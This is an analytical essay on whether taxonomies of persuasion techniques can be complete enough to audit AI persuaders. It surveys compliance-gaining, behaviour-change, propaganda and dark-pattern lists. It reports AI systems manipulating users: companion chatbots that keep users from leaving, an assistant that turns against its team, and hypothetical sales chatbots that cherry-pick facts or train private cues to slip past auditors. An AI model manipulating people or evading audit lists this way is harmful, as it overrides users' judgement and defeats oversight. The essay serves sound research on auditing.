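| Manipulative strategies | Pressure to conform; stirring up negative emotions; gaslighting; alienation of out-groups; scapegoating; threats; unfounded guarantees and illusory rewards | Higher |
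| Anthropomorphism | Self-reference ("I", "me"); human names or roles; simulated feelings; tone of voice; for robots and avatars, also human-like appearance, gaze, facial expression, touch and gesture | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness; shared interests; mimicry; praise and flattery; sycophancy; statements about a relationship with the user | Intermediate |
| Alteration of choice environment | Anchoring; defaults; decoy options; framing as gains or losses; cherry-picking | Intermediate |
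| Personalisation | Remembering the user; using identifying information; adapting to preferences, views, personality and mood | Lower |

They graded the process because outcomes vary too much between people. An AI system that persuades someone to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. Deception ranks high because, in their view, it always bypasses a person's rational judgement. Personalisation ranks low because it is often just considerate, as when a chatbot recommends the train to one traveller for its speed and to another for its lower carbon footprint. They describe the ordering as "not an exact science" and invite others to contest it.

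The six headings are different kinds of thing. Anthropomorphism happens in the user, who attributes human traits to software. Personalisation is something the system does to a message, and in Petty and Briñol's terms it is a variable, not a process. Deception depends on whether a message is true. "Manipulative strategies" is close to a catch-all, because El-Sayed and colleagues explain it as taking advantage of cognitive biases and heuristics, which is also part of how they define manipulation in general. The heading adds little to the seven features under it.

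El-Sayed and colleagues also use the word "mechanism" in different senses. In a footnote, it means psychological processes that explain mental and behavioural phenomena. Later, it means a model's "functionalities and attributes" that enable it to persuade. Gaslighting is a feature in their map, but they call it a mechanism when they discuss the grading.

This matters when someone counts mechanisms. The warranty message applies pressure to conform, which is a manipulative strategy, and it uses what the customer said about his daughter, which is personalisation. If the figure is false, the message is also deceptive. Two auditors could agree about everything in the message and still report different mechanisms, one at the top of the risk scale and the other at the bottom.

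The mixture makes more sense given that the map is meant to help developers find ways to reduce harm. A developer can switch off a chatbot's memory but can't remove a customer's tendency to follow a crowd. El-Sayed and colleagues report that Jigsaw, a Google unit, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. All three are in the map's specific tier. A classifier for "manipulative strategies" in general would need examples of every strategy, including those that nobody has described.

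The low grade for personalisation also depends on this purpose. It is a fair judgement about harm, but it would be a poor guide to what a persuader will turn to once someone enforces a list. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves point out that personalisation makes manipulation more effective, for instance when a system uses fearmongering on a person prone to anxiety. Personalisation could also make a manipulative method missing from the list more effective, and so raise R without any new mechanism.

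El-Sayed and colleagues call an exhaustive list "infeasible", but the number of mechanisms they have in mind is high partly because they divide them so finely. If gaslighting and the decoy effect count as separate mechanisms, there may well be hundreds more, but Petty and Briñol could place all of them under five processes. To that extent, the two teams disagree less than they seem to.

Their other reason, the lack of research, is a problem at any level of detail, because merging and splitting entries only rearranges what people already know. El-Sayed and colleagues reviewed the literature, held workshops with academics from fields such as philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and economics, and kept only mechanisms that existing work clearly linked to persuasion. This was a sensible way to keep out speculation, but it also excluded any strong form of influence that nobody had studied.

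## Have the existing lists stopped growing, and do they agree?

If people influence one another through a few mechanisms that psychologists already know, researchers who list influence techniques should be running out of new ones to add, and different teams' lists should be similar. Four fields have kept such lists long enough to check this: communication research on how people get others to comply, health psychology, automatic propaganda detection, and the study of dark patterns.

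Most entries on these lists are closer to tactics than to mechanisms, so a list can grow without weakening the finite-mechanisms reply. Splitting "reward" into "material reward" and "social reward", for example, lengthens the list without adding a mechanism. Growth counts against the reply only if the new entries describe influence that the old ones couldn't have covered.

### Compliance-gaining strategies

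Marwell and Schmitt's *Compliance-Gaining Behavior* (1967) proposed a "preliminary list" of the strategies people use to get others to do things. The list had 16 entries and used French and Raven's earlier theory of social power as its framework, according to *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025). It included promises and threats, which Cialdini left out of his principles. Eight of the 16 entries are positive and negative versions of the same four appeals. For example, one can tell a man that he will feel good about himself if he agrees, or bad about himself if he refuses. Counting each pair once gives 12 entries.

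Other researchers preferred to start from messages that people actually write. *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* (1981) argued that lists built this way are more valid and reliable. Lists then multiplied. In 1994, Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole found over 820 strategies in the academic literature and reduced them to 64, according to *Kellerman and Cole's 64 Compliance-gaining Strategies*, a page on the persuasion website Changing Minds. That is about 13 published strategies for each one kept, so most of the apparent growth since 1967 came from researchers renaming or subdividing each other's entries.

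Kellermann and Cole, who subtitled their article "Taxonomic Disorder and Strategic Confusion", complained that researchers defined the strategies in these lists vaguely and let them overlap. This makes their own merged total hard to interpret. If the definitions are vague, deciding whether to merge two strategies is partly guesswork about what the researchers meant, and a stricter or more lenient reader could have ended up with 40 strategies or 100.

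Muir and colleagues compiled a new list in 2025 because, as far as they knew, no universally accepted list covered all kinds of conversation. They screened 2,129 records, took strategies and techniques from 34 articles, and arrived at 42 techniques under seven headings. They kept only techniques that appeared in several kinds of conversation and excluded articles on mass persuasion, so the drop from 64 to 42 is not evidence that the lists are converging. Their list would leave out a technique that works in only one setting, even if it were very powerful there.

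They also looked for gaps by labelling 12 transcripts, including an online chat in which an adult tried to groom a volunteer posing as a child, several negotiations, and one conversation with no persuasion. They found no significant gaps. But they could label the conversation without persuasion too, which suggests that some entries are very broad. "Express opinion", "make a request" and "make a claim", for example, fit almost anything people say.

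Other entries split one technique into several. Muir and colleagues list forcefulness, intimidation and threats separately, but 164 people rated all three similarly for harm on a seven-point scale (5.92, 5.85 and 6.17). Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items people use or rate in similar ways, often shrinks such lists. David Buss collected 82 acts of influence in close relationships and reduced them to 12 factors.

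So in this field the number of names rose enormously, probably much more than the number of distinct kinds, which gives the reply some support. However, nearly 60 years after the "preliminary" list, researchers still have no final one.

### Behaviour change techniques

Health psychologists have compiled the most careful lists, because nobody can repeat a programme to help people stop smoking without knowing exactly what it did. They describe programmes in terms of "behaviour change techniques", the smallest components that could plausibly change what people do. An early list by Abraham and Michie had 22 techniques and four packages of techniques. *The Behavior Change Technique Taxonomy (v1) of 93 Hierarchically Clustered Techniques* (Michie, Richardson and colleagues, 2013) expanded the number to 93.

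The team began with 124 techniques from six published systems and removed duplicates and composites. Fourteen experts then rated the rest in two rounds and identified those that were unclear, redundant or overlapping, which brought the list down to 84. After trial coding of 45 programme descriptions, the team added five techniques and removed one. In the final check before publication, they added three more and split another. They expected to publish further versions, and compared their work to Linnaeus's classification of plants.

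Much of the increase from 22 to 93 consists of finer divisions. The published list separates social reward, material reward, self-reward and non-specific reward. Another ten entries are ways to schedule rewards and punishments, such as "thinning" and "chaining", and the experts who sorted the techniques thought of this group as "reinforcement". Michie and colleagues kept such divisions deliberately. They noticed that deleting every overlapping entry would lose detail by leaving only the broadest ones, such as "consequences" in place of "reward".

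They also gave 18 experts definitions of the techniques and asked them to group the techniques by "the mechanism of change", not by how someone delivers them. The experts made between 5 and 24 groups each, so they disagreed about the number of mechanisms by a factor of almost five. The task allowed no more than 24 groups. A statistical analysis of all the sortings favoured 16.

Two years earlier, Michie, van Stralen and West had scored 19 frameworks for changing behaviour on whether they were comprehensive. Their review, *The Behaviour Change Wheel* (2011), distinguished nine functions that a programme can serve, including education, persuasion, coercion and training, and seven kinds of policy. None of the frameworks covered all of them. But the functions and policies came from the frameworks themselves, so a function missing from all 19 would not have lowered any framework's score.

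Work on the 93 techniques has continued. *Behaviour change techniques taxonomy v1* (Corker, Marques and colleagues, 2023) collected feedback from users, and *The Behaviour Change Technique Ontology* (Marques, Wright and colleagues, 2024) turned the list into an ontology, a classification that also records how its entries relate to each other. The field distinguishes techniques from the processes through which they work, and *Linking behaviour change techniques to mechanisms of action* (Zhang, Schenk and colleagues, 2025) is one of the papers that connect the two. The reply depends on this distinction, and health psychologists evidently don't think that a list of techniques can substitute for a list of processes.

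### Propaganda techniques

In 1937 the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American organisation, published seven "propaganda devices". The modern lists come from computer scientists who want software to find propaganda in text. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) traces their growth. A 2019 list for English news articles had 18 techniques. A 2023 list had 23 and became the standard for SemEval, a series of competitions in which teams test language software on the same data. The version used in the 2026 paper, for parliamentary debates and social media posts, has 25. Researchers who study memes use a list of 22, two of which apply only to images.

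The list of 25 has two entries that the list of 23 lacks, "appeal to pity" and "false equivalence". Neither is a new form of influence. Speakers in ancient courts appealed to pity by bringing their weeping children before the jury, and false equivalence is an ordinary error of reasoning.

Another test is how much the extra entries improved coverage. Annotators marked 7,412 uses of the 25 techniques in Bulgarian, Polish and Russian texts. False equivalence was the rarest, with 74 uses (1%), compared with 1,110 (15%) for loaded language. Without false equivalence, the list would still have covered 99% of the marked uses.

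But the annotators could mark only techniques on a fixed list. They left about half of the Bulgarian and Polish sentences and about two fifths of the Russian ones unlabeled. Most of those sentences may well contain no persuasion, but if some contain a technique that nobody has named, this procedure can't reveal it.

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) lists 38 types of bias and propaganda, which Menzner and Leidner say cover substantially more than the best-known earlier lists. They developed the list through close reading, theory and trial annotation of 26,464 sentences. They also suggest that the core mechanisms of persuasion have remained largely consistent since Aristotle. Both claims can be true if the new types are tactics rather than core mechanisms, but the second is a broad historical judgement that their collection of sentences couldn't confirm.

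### Dark patterns

In 2024, Colin Gray and colleagues combined ten academic and regulatory lists into the catalogue of 64 dark-pattern types mentioned earlier. The 64 include broad headings as well as the specific patterns under them, so they aren't 64 separate ways to influence a user.

The newer classification has five top-level headings: sneaking, obstruction, interface interference, forced action and social engineering. Gray's 2018 classification also had five, but with "nagging" in place of "social engineering". The new heading covers false scarcity, urgency and claims about what other customers are doing. It was new to this kind of list, but Cialdini had described the techniques decades earlier. Counting only the top-level headings would miss the change, because social engineering was added as nagging moved to a lower level.

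The older lists of persuasion principles also omit some of the mechanisms here. None of Cialdini's principles describes obstruction, which means making an option harder to use, as when a subscription takes a phone call to cancel. Obstruction arguably isn't persuasion, since nobody's mind has to change, but a company under a rule against persuasive tricks could still turn to it.

Later additions have mostly come from new settings, such as the web-browsing agents in *DECEPTICON* and the relationship-simulating chatbots in the EU's leaked draft. It is harder to tell whether a simulated friendship is just a new form of liking than whether a fake countdown is a form of scarcity.

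### When do compilers stop?

A list stops growing when its compilers decide it is finished, for good or bad reasons. Robert Nickerson, Upkar Varshney and Jan Muntermann published the best-known stopping rules in 2013, for researchers in information systems. Under these rules, compilers should go through their material in rounds. They can stop once they have examined all the objects they want to classify, or a representative sample, and the latest round has produced no new categories and no reason to merge or split the old ones. Every category must also have at least one real example, and the compilers should judge whether the result is concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

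These rules are sensible, and stricter than what many compilers do. The list of 93 behaviour change techniques would fail the rule about new categories, because the team was still adding techniques at the final check. Requiring a real example for every category keeps out categories that someone has only imagined, but it also excludes possible methods that nobody has tried. Nickerson and colleagues included "extendible" in the requirements because they expected new objects to turn up.

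Someone who compiles a list and satisfies every rule has learned only that the material they examined contains no further categories. For example, a person who sorts ten thousand sales emails until no new category appears may know sales emails well, but has learned little about conversations that last for months.

### A list of 48 and a list of 23

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to build a list from raw material. It used 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had reviewed, over three quarters of which were false or misleading. The language model GPT-4o labelled each claim with up to five persuasion tactics, without a fixed list to choose from. This produced about 28,000 differently worded tactics, which two researchers merged into 48 strategies. They then sorted most of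 these into 13 groups, including six of Cialdini's seven principles.

The 13 groups cover over 99.9% of the claims, but this high use coverage supports the reply less strongly than it appears to. A claim counts as covered if any one of its strategies belongs to a group, and two very broad groups, emotional appeals and appeals to authority, each appear in about 65% of claims. A claim that combined an ordinary emotional appeal with an unknown trick would therefore count as covered.

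Eleven of the list's 48 strategies, including false causality, character assassination and the strawman argument, belong to none of the 13 groups. The groups therefore have a type coverage of 37 out of 48, or 77%, even when measured only against the list they came from. Their use coverage is still nearly perfect because almost every claim that uses one of the eleven also uses one of the other 37.

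The merging step may also have removed some rare tactics. GPT-4o recorded over 922,000 uses of its 28,000 tactics, while the final 48 strategies contain about 9,600 of those tactics and 833,000 uses. So roughly two thirds of the tactics, but only a tenth of the uses, were left out. Nothing was lost if these were duplicates or poorly worded labels, but any that were merely rare are where a search for unfamiliar methods would begin.

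The material also limits which mechanisms anyone could find in it. Reciprocation, one of the best-documented mechanisms in psychology, is the only Cialdini principle that doesn't appear in the more than 200,000 examples of persuasion. Guo and colleagues think this is because it needs an exchange between people, whereas their material consists of single claims.

Guo and colleagues compared their 48 strategies with the 23 SemEval techniques. They found a direct counterpart, with nearly the same definition, for 13 of the 23 techniques and a partial counterpart for another seven. The table gives some examples.

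| SemEval technique | Closest of the 48 strategies | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to popularity | Bandwagon effect | Direct |
| Appeal to time | Urgency | Direct |
| Causal oversimplification | False causality; oversimplification | Direct |
| Loaded language | Emotional appeal | Partial |
| Slogans | Call to action | Partial |
| Appeal to hypocrisy | None | None |
| Red herring | None | None |
| Conversation killer | None | None |

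Twenty matches out of 23 is good agreement, especially for lists that different teams made from different texts. The agreement is much weaker in the other direction, since 25 of the 48 strategies appear nowhere in the comparison. Some of these are common. False attribution, which means citing a reputable source for false or misleading information, appears in 23.7% of the claims, and cherry-picking appears in 20.4%.

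Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the texts. The SemEval techniques describe rhetoric in news, which may be entirely true, while fact-checked claims often fake or distort the evidence. Most of the missing strategies are ways of doing this. This is a larger omission than a missing subdivision, because the SemEval list has no entry for plain fabrication. Deception was already a known mechanism, though. El-Sayed and colleagues put it in the top tier of their map, and it is familiar to consumer lawyers.

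### How many kinds are missing?

Biologists have a method for counting fish that they can't see. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake. The same logic gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of influence exist, with two lists in place of two catches:

**Total kinds ≈ (entries on list A × entries on list B) ÷ entries they share**

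With the two lists above, this gives 23 × 48 ÷ 20, or about 55. If only direct matches count, it gives 23 × 48 ÷ 13, or about 85. (This arithmetic is not Guo and colleagues' own. They made the comparison but did not use it to estimate a total.)

The two lists together contain 51 kinds, counting the 48 strategies and the three SemEval techniques without a counterpart. An estimate of 55 would mean that only about four are missing, which would strongly support the reply. If only direct matches count, the lists together contain 58 kinds, and about 27 are missing.

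The estimate also depends on which list you count matches from. Some SemEval techniques correspond to two strategies, so the 20 techniques with a counterpart match 23 strategies.

| What counts as a match | Total, counting matched SemEval techniques | Total, counting matched strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct or partial | 55 | 48 |
| Direct only | 85 | 74 |

The figure of 48 is too low, because the two lists already contain 51 kinds. The problem arises because comparing the lists can require deciding whether one kind on the first is the same as two on the second, which biologists never have to do when they compare two catches of fish.

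There is also reason to think that all four figures are too low. The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a technique on one list is no more likely than any other technique to appear on the second. These lists aren't independent, because their compilers read the same textbooks and learned the same names for fallacies. GPT-4o wasn't given a fixed list, but it presumably learned those names from its training data. Some techniques are also easier to notice than others, so they are likely to appear on any list.

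An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are 100 kinds of influence, 50 conspicuous and 50 subtle. Two teams work separately, and each finds 80% of the conspicuous kinds and 10% of the subtle ones, so each list has 40 + 5 = 45 entries. On average the lists share 32 conspicuous kinds and half a subtle one, or 32.5. The formula gives 45 × 45 ÷ 32.5, which is about 62. The teams would conclude that they had found most of what exists, but the estimate would leave out 38 kinds, nearly all of them subtle.

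Dependence between the lists can also push the estimate up. If two teams study very different texts and so find different things, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total rises. The contrast between news rhetoric and fact-checked falsehoods probably has some effect of this kind. But both lists come from written public texts, so neither was likely to include methods that need a private, two-way conversation, and the formula can't account for methods that both lists were bound to miss.

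### How often will something new appear?

A different estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, concerns use rather than kinds. Suppose researchers openly code 500 messages from a sales chatbot and give each message one label. Most labels come up many times, but six of them come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next message will use a method not yet seen is:

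**Methods seen exactly once ÷ messages coded = 6 ÷ 500 = 1.2%**

To see why this works, imagine taking one of the 500 messages out at random. The chance of picking one of the six unique messages is 6 in 500, and in that case the method would be new to someone who had read only the other 499. The next message from the chatbot is in much the same position with respect to the first 500. (The figures are again invented.)

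This estimator has an advantage over the fish method because it needs only one body of messages and makes no assumption about how many methods exist. It would be a good routine check for an auditor if the coding is open. With a fixed list, coders can only put new methods in a residual class, which they would then have to sort separately.

However, the 1.2% may represent a single unseen method that turns up about once in 80 messages, or a hundred methods that each turn up once in 8,000. The estimate also depends on how finely the coders divide methods. If they treated "asks about the daughter" and "asks about the dog" as two methods, more labels would appear only once, and the estimate would rise even though the chatbot's behavior hadn't changed.

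More importantly, the estimate is valid only while the chatbot keeps choosing messages the same way, and a company that enforces a list creates an incentive for that to change. A method that used to appear once in 8,000 messages may become the standard opening within a week if it increases sales. The software could find such a method by chance. If it tried 10,000 variations and 1.2% of them used unseen methods, about 120 would do so, and the software would need to detect only one success.

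The estimate of total kinds doesn't limit R either. R depends on how strong the unlisted methods are, which neither formula includes, and hardly at all on how many there are. R could be close to 1 with only four kinds missing if one of them were very effective, and close to 0 with 27 missing if they were all weak.

Guo and colleagues had a language model try to write more persuasive falsehoods, but only with methods on their list. They asked GPT-4o for 2,000 false claims about recent events, giving it increasing amounts of information about the 48 strategies. A language model simulating survey respondents then rated how believable the claims were on a seven-point scale. The average rose from 2.68 with no information about the strategies to 2.94 with a full account of which groups of strategies tend to appear together. Claims about the same events that had really circulated scored 3.13.

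The remaining difference of 0.19 may come from the topics of the real claims or from how the simulated respondents judged them. It could also mean that people who spread falsehoods use something the 48 strategies don't describe. Measuring how much influence lies outside the list would require the opposite experiment, in which a model is rewarded for claims that persuade people without using any of the 48.

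## Are there forms of influence that no listed mechanism would have predicted?

People can find a name for almost any influence once they know it worked. When an Arizona jeweller's turquoise sold out at double the price, Cialdini explained it with the rule "expensive = good". But someone who knew only his principles before the sale would probably have expected the higher price to put tourists off.

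To test a list fairly, an auditor therefore has to apply it before she knows the result. She sees the list and everything the persuader showed people, but not what those people did next. She marks whatever she expects to influence them, and notes the direction and the entry it falls under. The list covers a case only if she marks it. The material should include plenty of harmless messages, so that she can't succeed by marking everything. Broad entries such as "simple cue" do poorly on this test because they give her no reason to pick one message over another, even though they fit nearly any influence afterwards.

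### Learned cues

*Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* describes a well-known bias in people who are learning when to act and when to hold back. A cue that signals a possible win makes acting more attractive, and a cue that signals a possible loss makes it less attractive. This effect adds to whatever people have learned about the action itself.

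Suppose the laptop retailer's chatbot shows a green leaf beside every message that brings a customer a refund, a free upgrade or a solved problem. After six months, it shows the leaf beside an offer of a three-year warranty. If conditioning works here as it does in the laboratory, the leaf will make the warranty more appealing to that customer, though it would mean nothing to someone who hadn't seen the earlier messages.

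A defender of the finite-mechanisms reply would classify this as mere association, which Petty and Briñol already include among their processes. That is correct, and it lets the auditor search the customer's history for a signal that used to accompany good news and now accompanies a sales offer. But if she sees only the warranty message, she has no reason to suspect the leaf.

Learned cues complicate the claim that mechanisms are stable. Conditioning itself is presumably as stable as anything in psychology, but a persuader can create a particular cue's strength. Advertisers have done this for generations with jingles and logos. Everyone heard the same jingle, so a regulator could learn to recognise it. A chatbot could train a different cue for each customer, and any list of dangerous cues would then be out of date by the time it was written.

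### An adversary that had no list of biases

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built software that learned to steer people without being told about any psychological mechanism. For each of three simple tasks, they trained a neural network to predict people's choices, trained an "adversary" by trial and error to steer the network's simulated choices, and then tested the adversary on real people.

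| Task | What the adversary controlled | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares, again and again, to find rewards | When each square would pay, with exactly 25 rewards for each | 157 | People chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% for no bias |
| Press a key for common signals and hold back for rare ones | The order of the signals, with the number of each kind fixed | 139 | People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
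| Invest money with a partner over ten rounds | How much the partner repaid | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random |

(They also trained an investment partner to aim for equal earnings. In a test on 155 people, it narrowed the gap between the two players.)

A defender of the list can easily explain the investment task. The adversary made generous repayments early on, then cut them sharply, and repaid nothing in the last round. This is reciprocation followed by betrayal, which a fraud investigator would have recognised from the plan alone. In the key-pressing task, the adversary placed more of the rare signals near the end, when people were already making more mistakes. Psychologists know about lapses of attention, but lists of persuasion methods rarely include them, and exploiting them is arguably not persuasion.

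The task with the squares is the hard case for a list of mechanisms. The adversary mostly assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it. If someone tended to try the other square and then switch back, the adversary placed a reward there just after they had left. People therefore rarely saw those rewards, although the feedback on every choice was accurate.

The defender's best classification is probably "alteration of choice environment", from El-Sayed and colleagues' map. But an auditor using that map would have checked the totals, found 25 rewards on each side and no false statements, and had little reason to object. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the tendencies their adversary exploited are "distilled, implicit generalizations" of the traditional cognitive biases. This guess is reasonable, but they made it after the experiment, and they leave the exact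 relationship to future research.

The defender has better evidence from a competition that used the same kind of task. The organisers asked researchers to bias people towards one of two options, again with 25 rewards for each, and tested the entries on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe an algorithm they wrote by hand from one psychological idea, that people enjoy finding and following patterns. It rewarded the target option at regular, slowly lengthening intervals, and broke off the pattern whenever someone tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the same rate as with the adversary that had learned its own methods. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but an algorithm designed around a mechanism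 someone could name was about as effective as one whose mechanism nobody had named.

A list would not necessarily have included attraction to patterns. It isn't one of Cialdini's principles or a heading in the Google DeepMind map, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call direct evidence that people value regularity "scarce", so a compiler who admits only well-established mechanisms would have left it out. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the pattern, since their algorithm hid rewards on the other option too.

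The competition doesn't settle whether named principles are generally better than learned models. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their algorithm, which used a psychological principle, beat every other entry. Loewenstein, in *Towards Choice Engineering*, reports that quantitative models were the most effective method. Perhaps the two accounts compare different groups of entries.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) describes another experiment, in which an AI assistant helped teams of people for ten rounds and then worked against them for fifteen. With 12 teams, the assistant planned its attack using a cognitive model that researchers had specified in advance, and the damage was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.12). With 13 other teams, it used a model learned from data and did significantly more harm. The study is small, but this result would be expected if people have exploitable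 habits that the researchers' model leaves out.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) describes a trial with 233 people in which chatbots tried to steer financial and emotional decisions. A chatbot given only a manipulative goal was about as effective as one also given a set of established psychological strategies. This does not establish that the first chatbot used unlisted methods, because language models are trained on a great deal of writing about persuasion, and it may have used the established strategies without being given them.

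The claim that psychologists already know the strong mechanisms also depends on how widely they have looked. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* argues that a scientific community can work for decades with a restricted set of assumptions, even when different assumptions would predict behaviour better. If so, a long research tradition is weaker evidence that the list is complete than its length suggests.

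### Pictures altered to fool machines

Tiny changes to an image's pixels can make image-recognition software mistake an elephant for a clock, while people notice at most a little noise. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that these changes also have a small effect on people, although engineers had long assumed they affected only machines.

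In one experiment, 38 people very briefly saw pictures altered to suggest a false category, then chose between that category and the true one. They made more errors, probably by 4 to 9 percentage points, than when the same alteration was upside down, which largely destroys its effect on machines. In three other experiments, each with nearly 400 people and no time limit, participants saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose, for example, which looked more like a cat. They picked the same version as the machines more often than chance, by an estimated 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. Some of the alterations changed no pixel by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

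*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) had already reported an effect on people who saw pictures briefly, but not everyone accepts that people and machines share this weakness. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines was weak, and fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as the choice of images and the available answers. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) denies that human vision has any known adversarial images in the proper sense of the term.

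I think these findings are largely compatible.

People who have to choose between two nearly identical pictures may lean slightly towards the machines' answer, but nobody mistakes the elephant for a clock.

The defender could call the alteration a form of misrepresentation, or say that a change in perception isn't persuasion. Neither answer helps the auditor, who can't find the alteration by looking at the picture and would need the original or her own image-recognition software to detect it. This case fails the foresight test more plainly than any other here. But the effect is small even when people have nothing else to go on, and these experiments don't show that it could persuade someone to buy a laptop. On present evidence, it adds very little to R, the share of the largest attainable effect that remains available outside the list.

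### Influence that no single message contains

Suppose there are 40 equally important facts about a laptop brand, 20 favourable and 20 unfavourable. Each week the retailer's chatbot tells a customer a different favourable fact, and he assumes that he is hearing a fair selection. If each fact multiplies his odds that the brand is reliable by 1.2, the first message raises his confidence from 50% to about 55%. After 20 weeks, his odds have grown by a factor of 1.2 to the power of 20, or about 38, and his confidence is about 97%. If he had heard all 40 facts, he would still be at 50%.

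This is cherry-picking, which the Google DeepMind map already includes. But an auditor who reads only the message from week nine will find one true sentence about a laptop. If she had all 20 messages and the 40 facts, she would almost certainly notice the pattern, because a random selection would contain only favourable facts about once in 138 billion times. The list is adequate here if she applies it to the whole record and can find out what the chatbot left out.

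That second condition is harder to meet when software recommends videos or products from a catalogue of millions. An auditor can't easily say what a fair selection would have been. *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making* summarises research suggesting that recommendation algorithms may shape people's choices as well as predict their tastes, partly by limiting what they discover.

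Influence can also reach someone through another person. The chatbot might persuade the customer's daughter that she needs the expensive model and leave her to ask her father for it. He then hears a sincere request from someone he loves. The defender can classify this under liking or unity, together with whatever persuaded the daughter, so no new mechanism seems necessary. But the chatbot sent the father no messages, so an auditor could detect its influence on him only by reading the daughter's conversation and realising that the two customers are related.

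### Goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer users a chatbot as a friend, partner or source of support. They held 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps, said goodbye at the end of each, and recorded the reply. Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in 374 of their combined 1,000 replies. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, hints at something the user would miss, and role-played physical restraint.

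In an experiment to measure the effect, 1,161 people chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot gave a neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When it replied "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the neutral one.

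De Freitas and colleagues describe this as an "unrecognized mechanism", but they explain it with two old ones. The hint of one more thing makes people curious by pointing to a gap in what they know, an idea the researchers trace to a 1994 paper. The more possessive replies cause reactance, the anger people feel when someone tries to restrict their freedom, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s. So the tactics and their timing are new, but they probably work through known mechanisms.

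The list still has to include the mechanisms, and curiosity is not one of Cialdini's principles. A defender might classify the hint as scarcity, since De Freitas and colleagues call it "fear of missing out", but the chatbot doesn't suggest that anything is in short supply. The reply that worked through curiosity was the strongest of the five in this experiment, although the invented figures for the laptop retailer had ranked curiosity as the weakest of five levers, which seemed plausible.

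An auditor with the Google DeepMind map would do better with "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" She would mark it as simulated feeling, and she would presumably expect it to work through guilt. But guilt didn't explain any of the effects. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages, as some of them wrote back to object. Compilers of persuasion lists have little reason to include anger of this kind, because it is usually why pressure fails. For a company that earns money from activity, however, a complaint can be as useful as a compliment. (These explanations are less certain than the effects themselves, because they rest on what people said afterwards about their feelings.)

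Concern for its reputation may not deter a company from using the most effective reply either. In a further experiment with 1,137 people, participants found the curiosity message more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them significantly more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. The possessive and restraining replies made them significantly more inclined to do both.

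### 42 strategies over three turns

An auditor who can recognise each method may still miss the combined effect of several. Wei and colleagues used conversations in which the persuader had three turns, and sorted its arguments into 42 strategies. If the persuader uses one strategy per turn and can repeat strategies, there are 42 × 42 × 42 = 74,088 possible sequences. They measured how strongly each individual strategy was associated with a change in the listener's belief.

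Screening strategies one at a time achieves more than the large number suggests. A ban on the 11 strategies that they class as misaligned also rules out every sequence that contains one of them, which is 44,297 of the 74,088. That leaves 31 × 31 × 31 = 29,791 sequences made entirely of permitted strategies. The auditor can ignore these if effects roughly add up:

**Effect of A, then B, then C ≈ effect of A + effect of B + effect of C**

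In that case, 42 measurements are enough. If no permitted strategy adds more than 1 percentage point to sales, no permitted sequence of three can add more than about 3 points.

Sometimes a message's effect depends little on how long the conversation has lasted. De Freitas and colleagues tested the curiosity message on 1,160 people after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation, and its effect was practically the same. An auditor could therefore assess that message after either length of conversation. The researchers caution that much longer or more intimate conversations might strengthen other tactics, especially those that rely on guilt.

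Cialdini and Ascani's study of blood donation is a clear case in which the combined effect of two requests differs from the sum of their separate effects. When students were first asked for a long-term commitment to give blood, agreement to a single donation rose from 33% to 55%. Tested alone, the larger request would have looked useless because people refuse it, so simple addition would have predicted no gain. A defender can add well-known sequences like this one to the list as separate entries, and Cialdini does discuss this one as a form of reciprocation, but that only works for sequences somebody has already noticed.

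The order of signals alone can also affect behavior. In the key-pressing task, Dezfouli and colleagues kept the number of each signal the same, and their adversary still increased errors by 23% by rearranging them, which checking the signals individually would not have revealed.

An auditor could not feasibly test every sequence of strategies. With about 200 people per condition, as in the goodbye experiment, she would need 8,400 people to test the 42 strategies separately, 352,800 to test every ordered pair, and nearly 15 million to test every sequence of three. A large retailer's chatbot might have that many conversations in a year.

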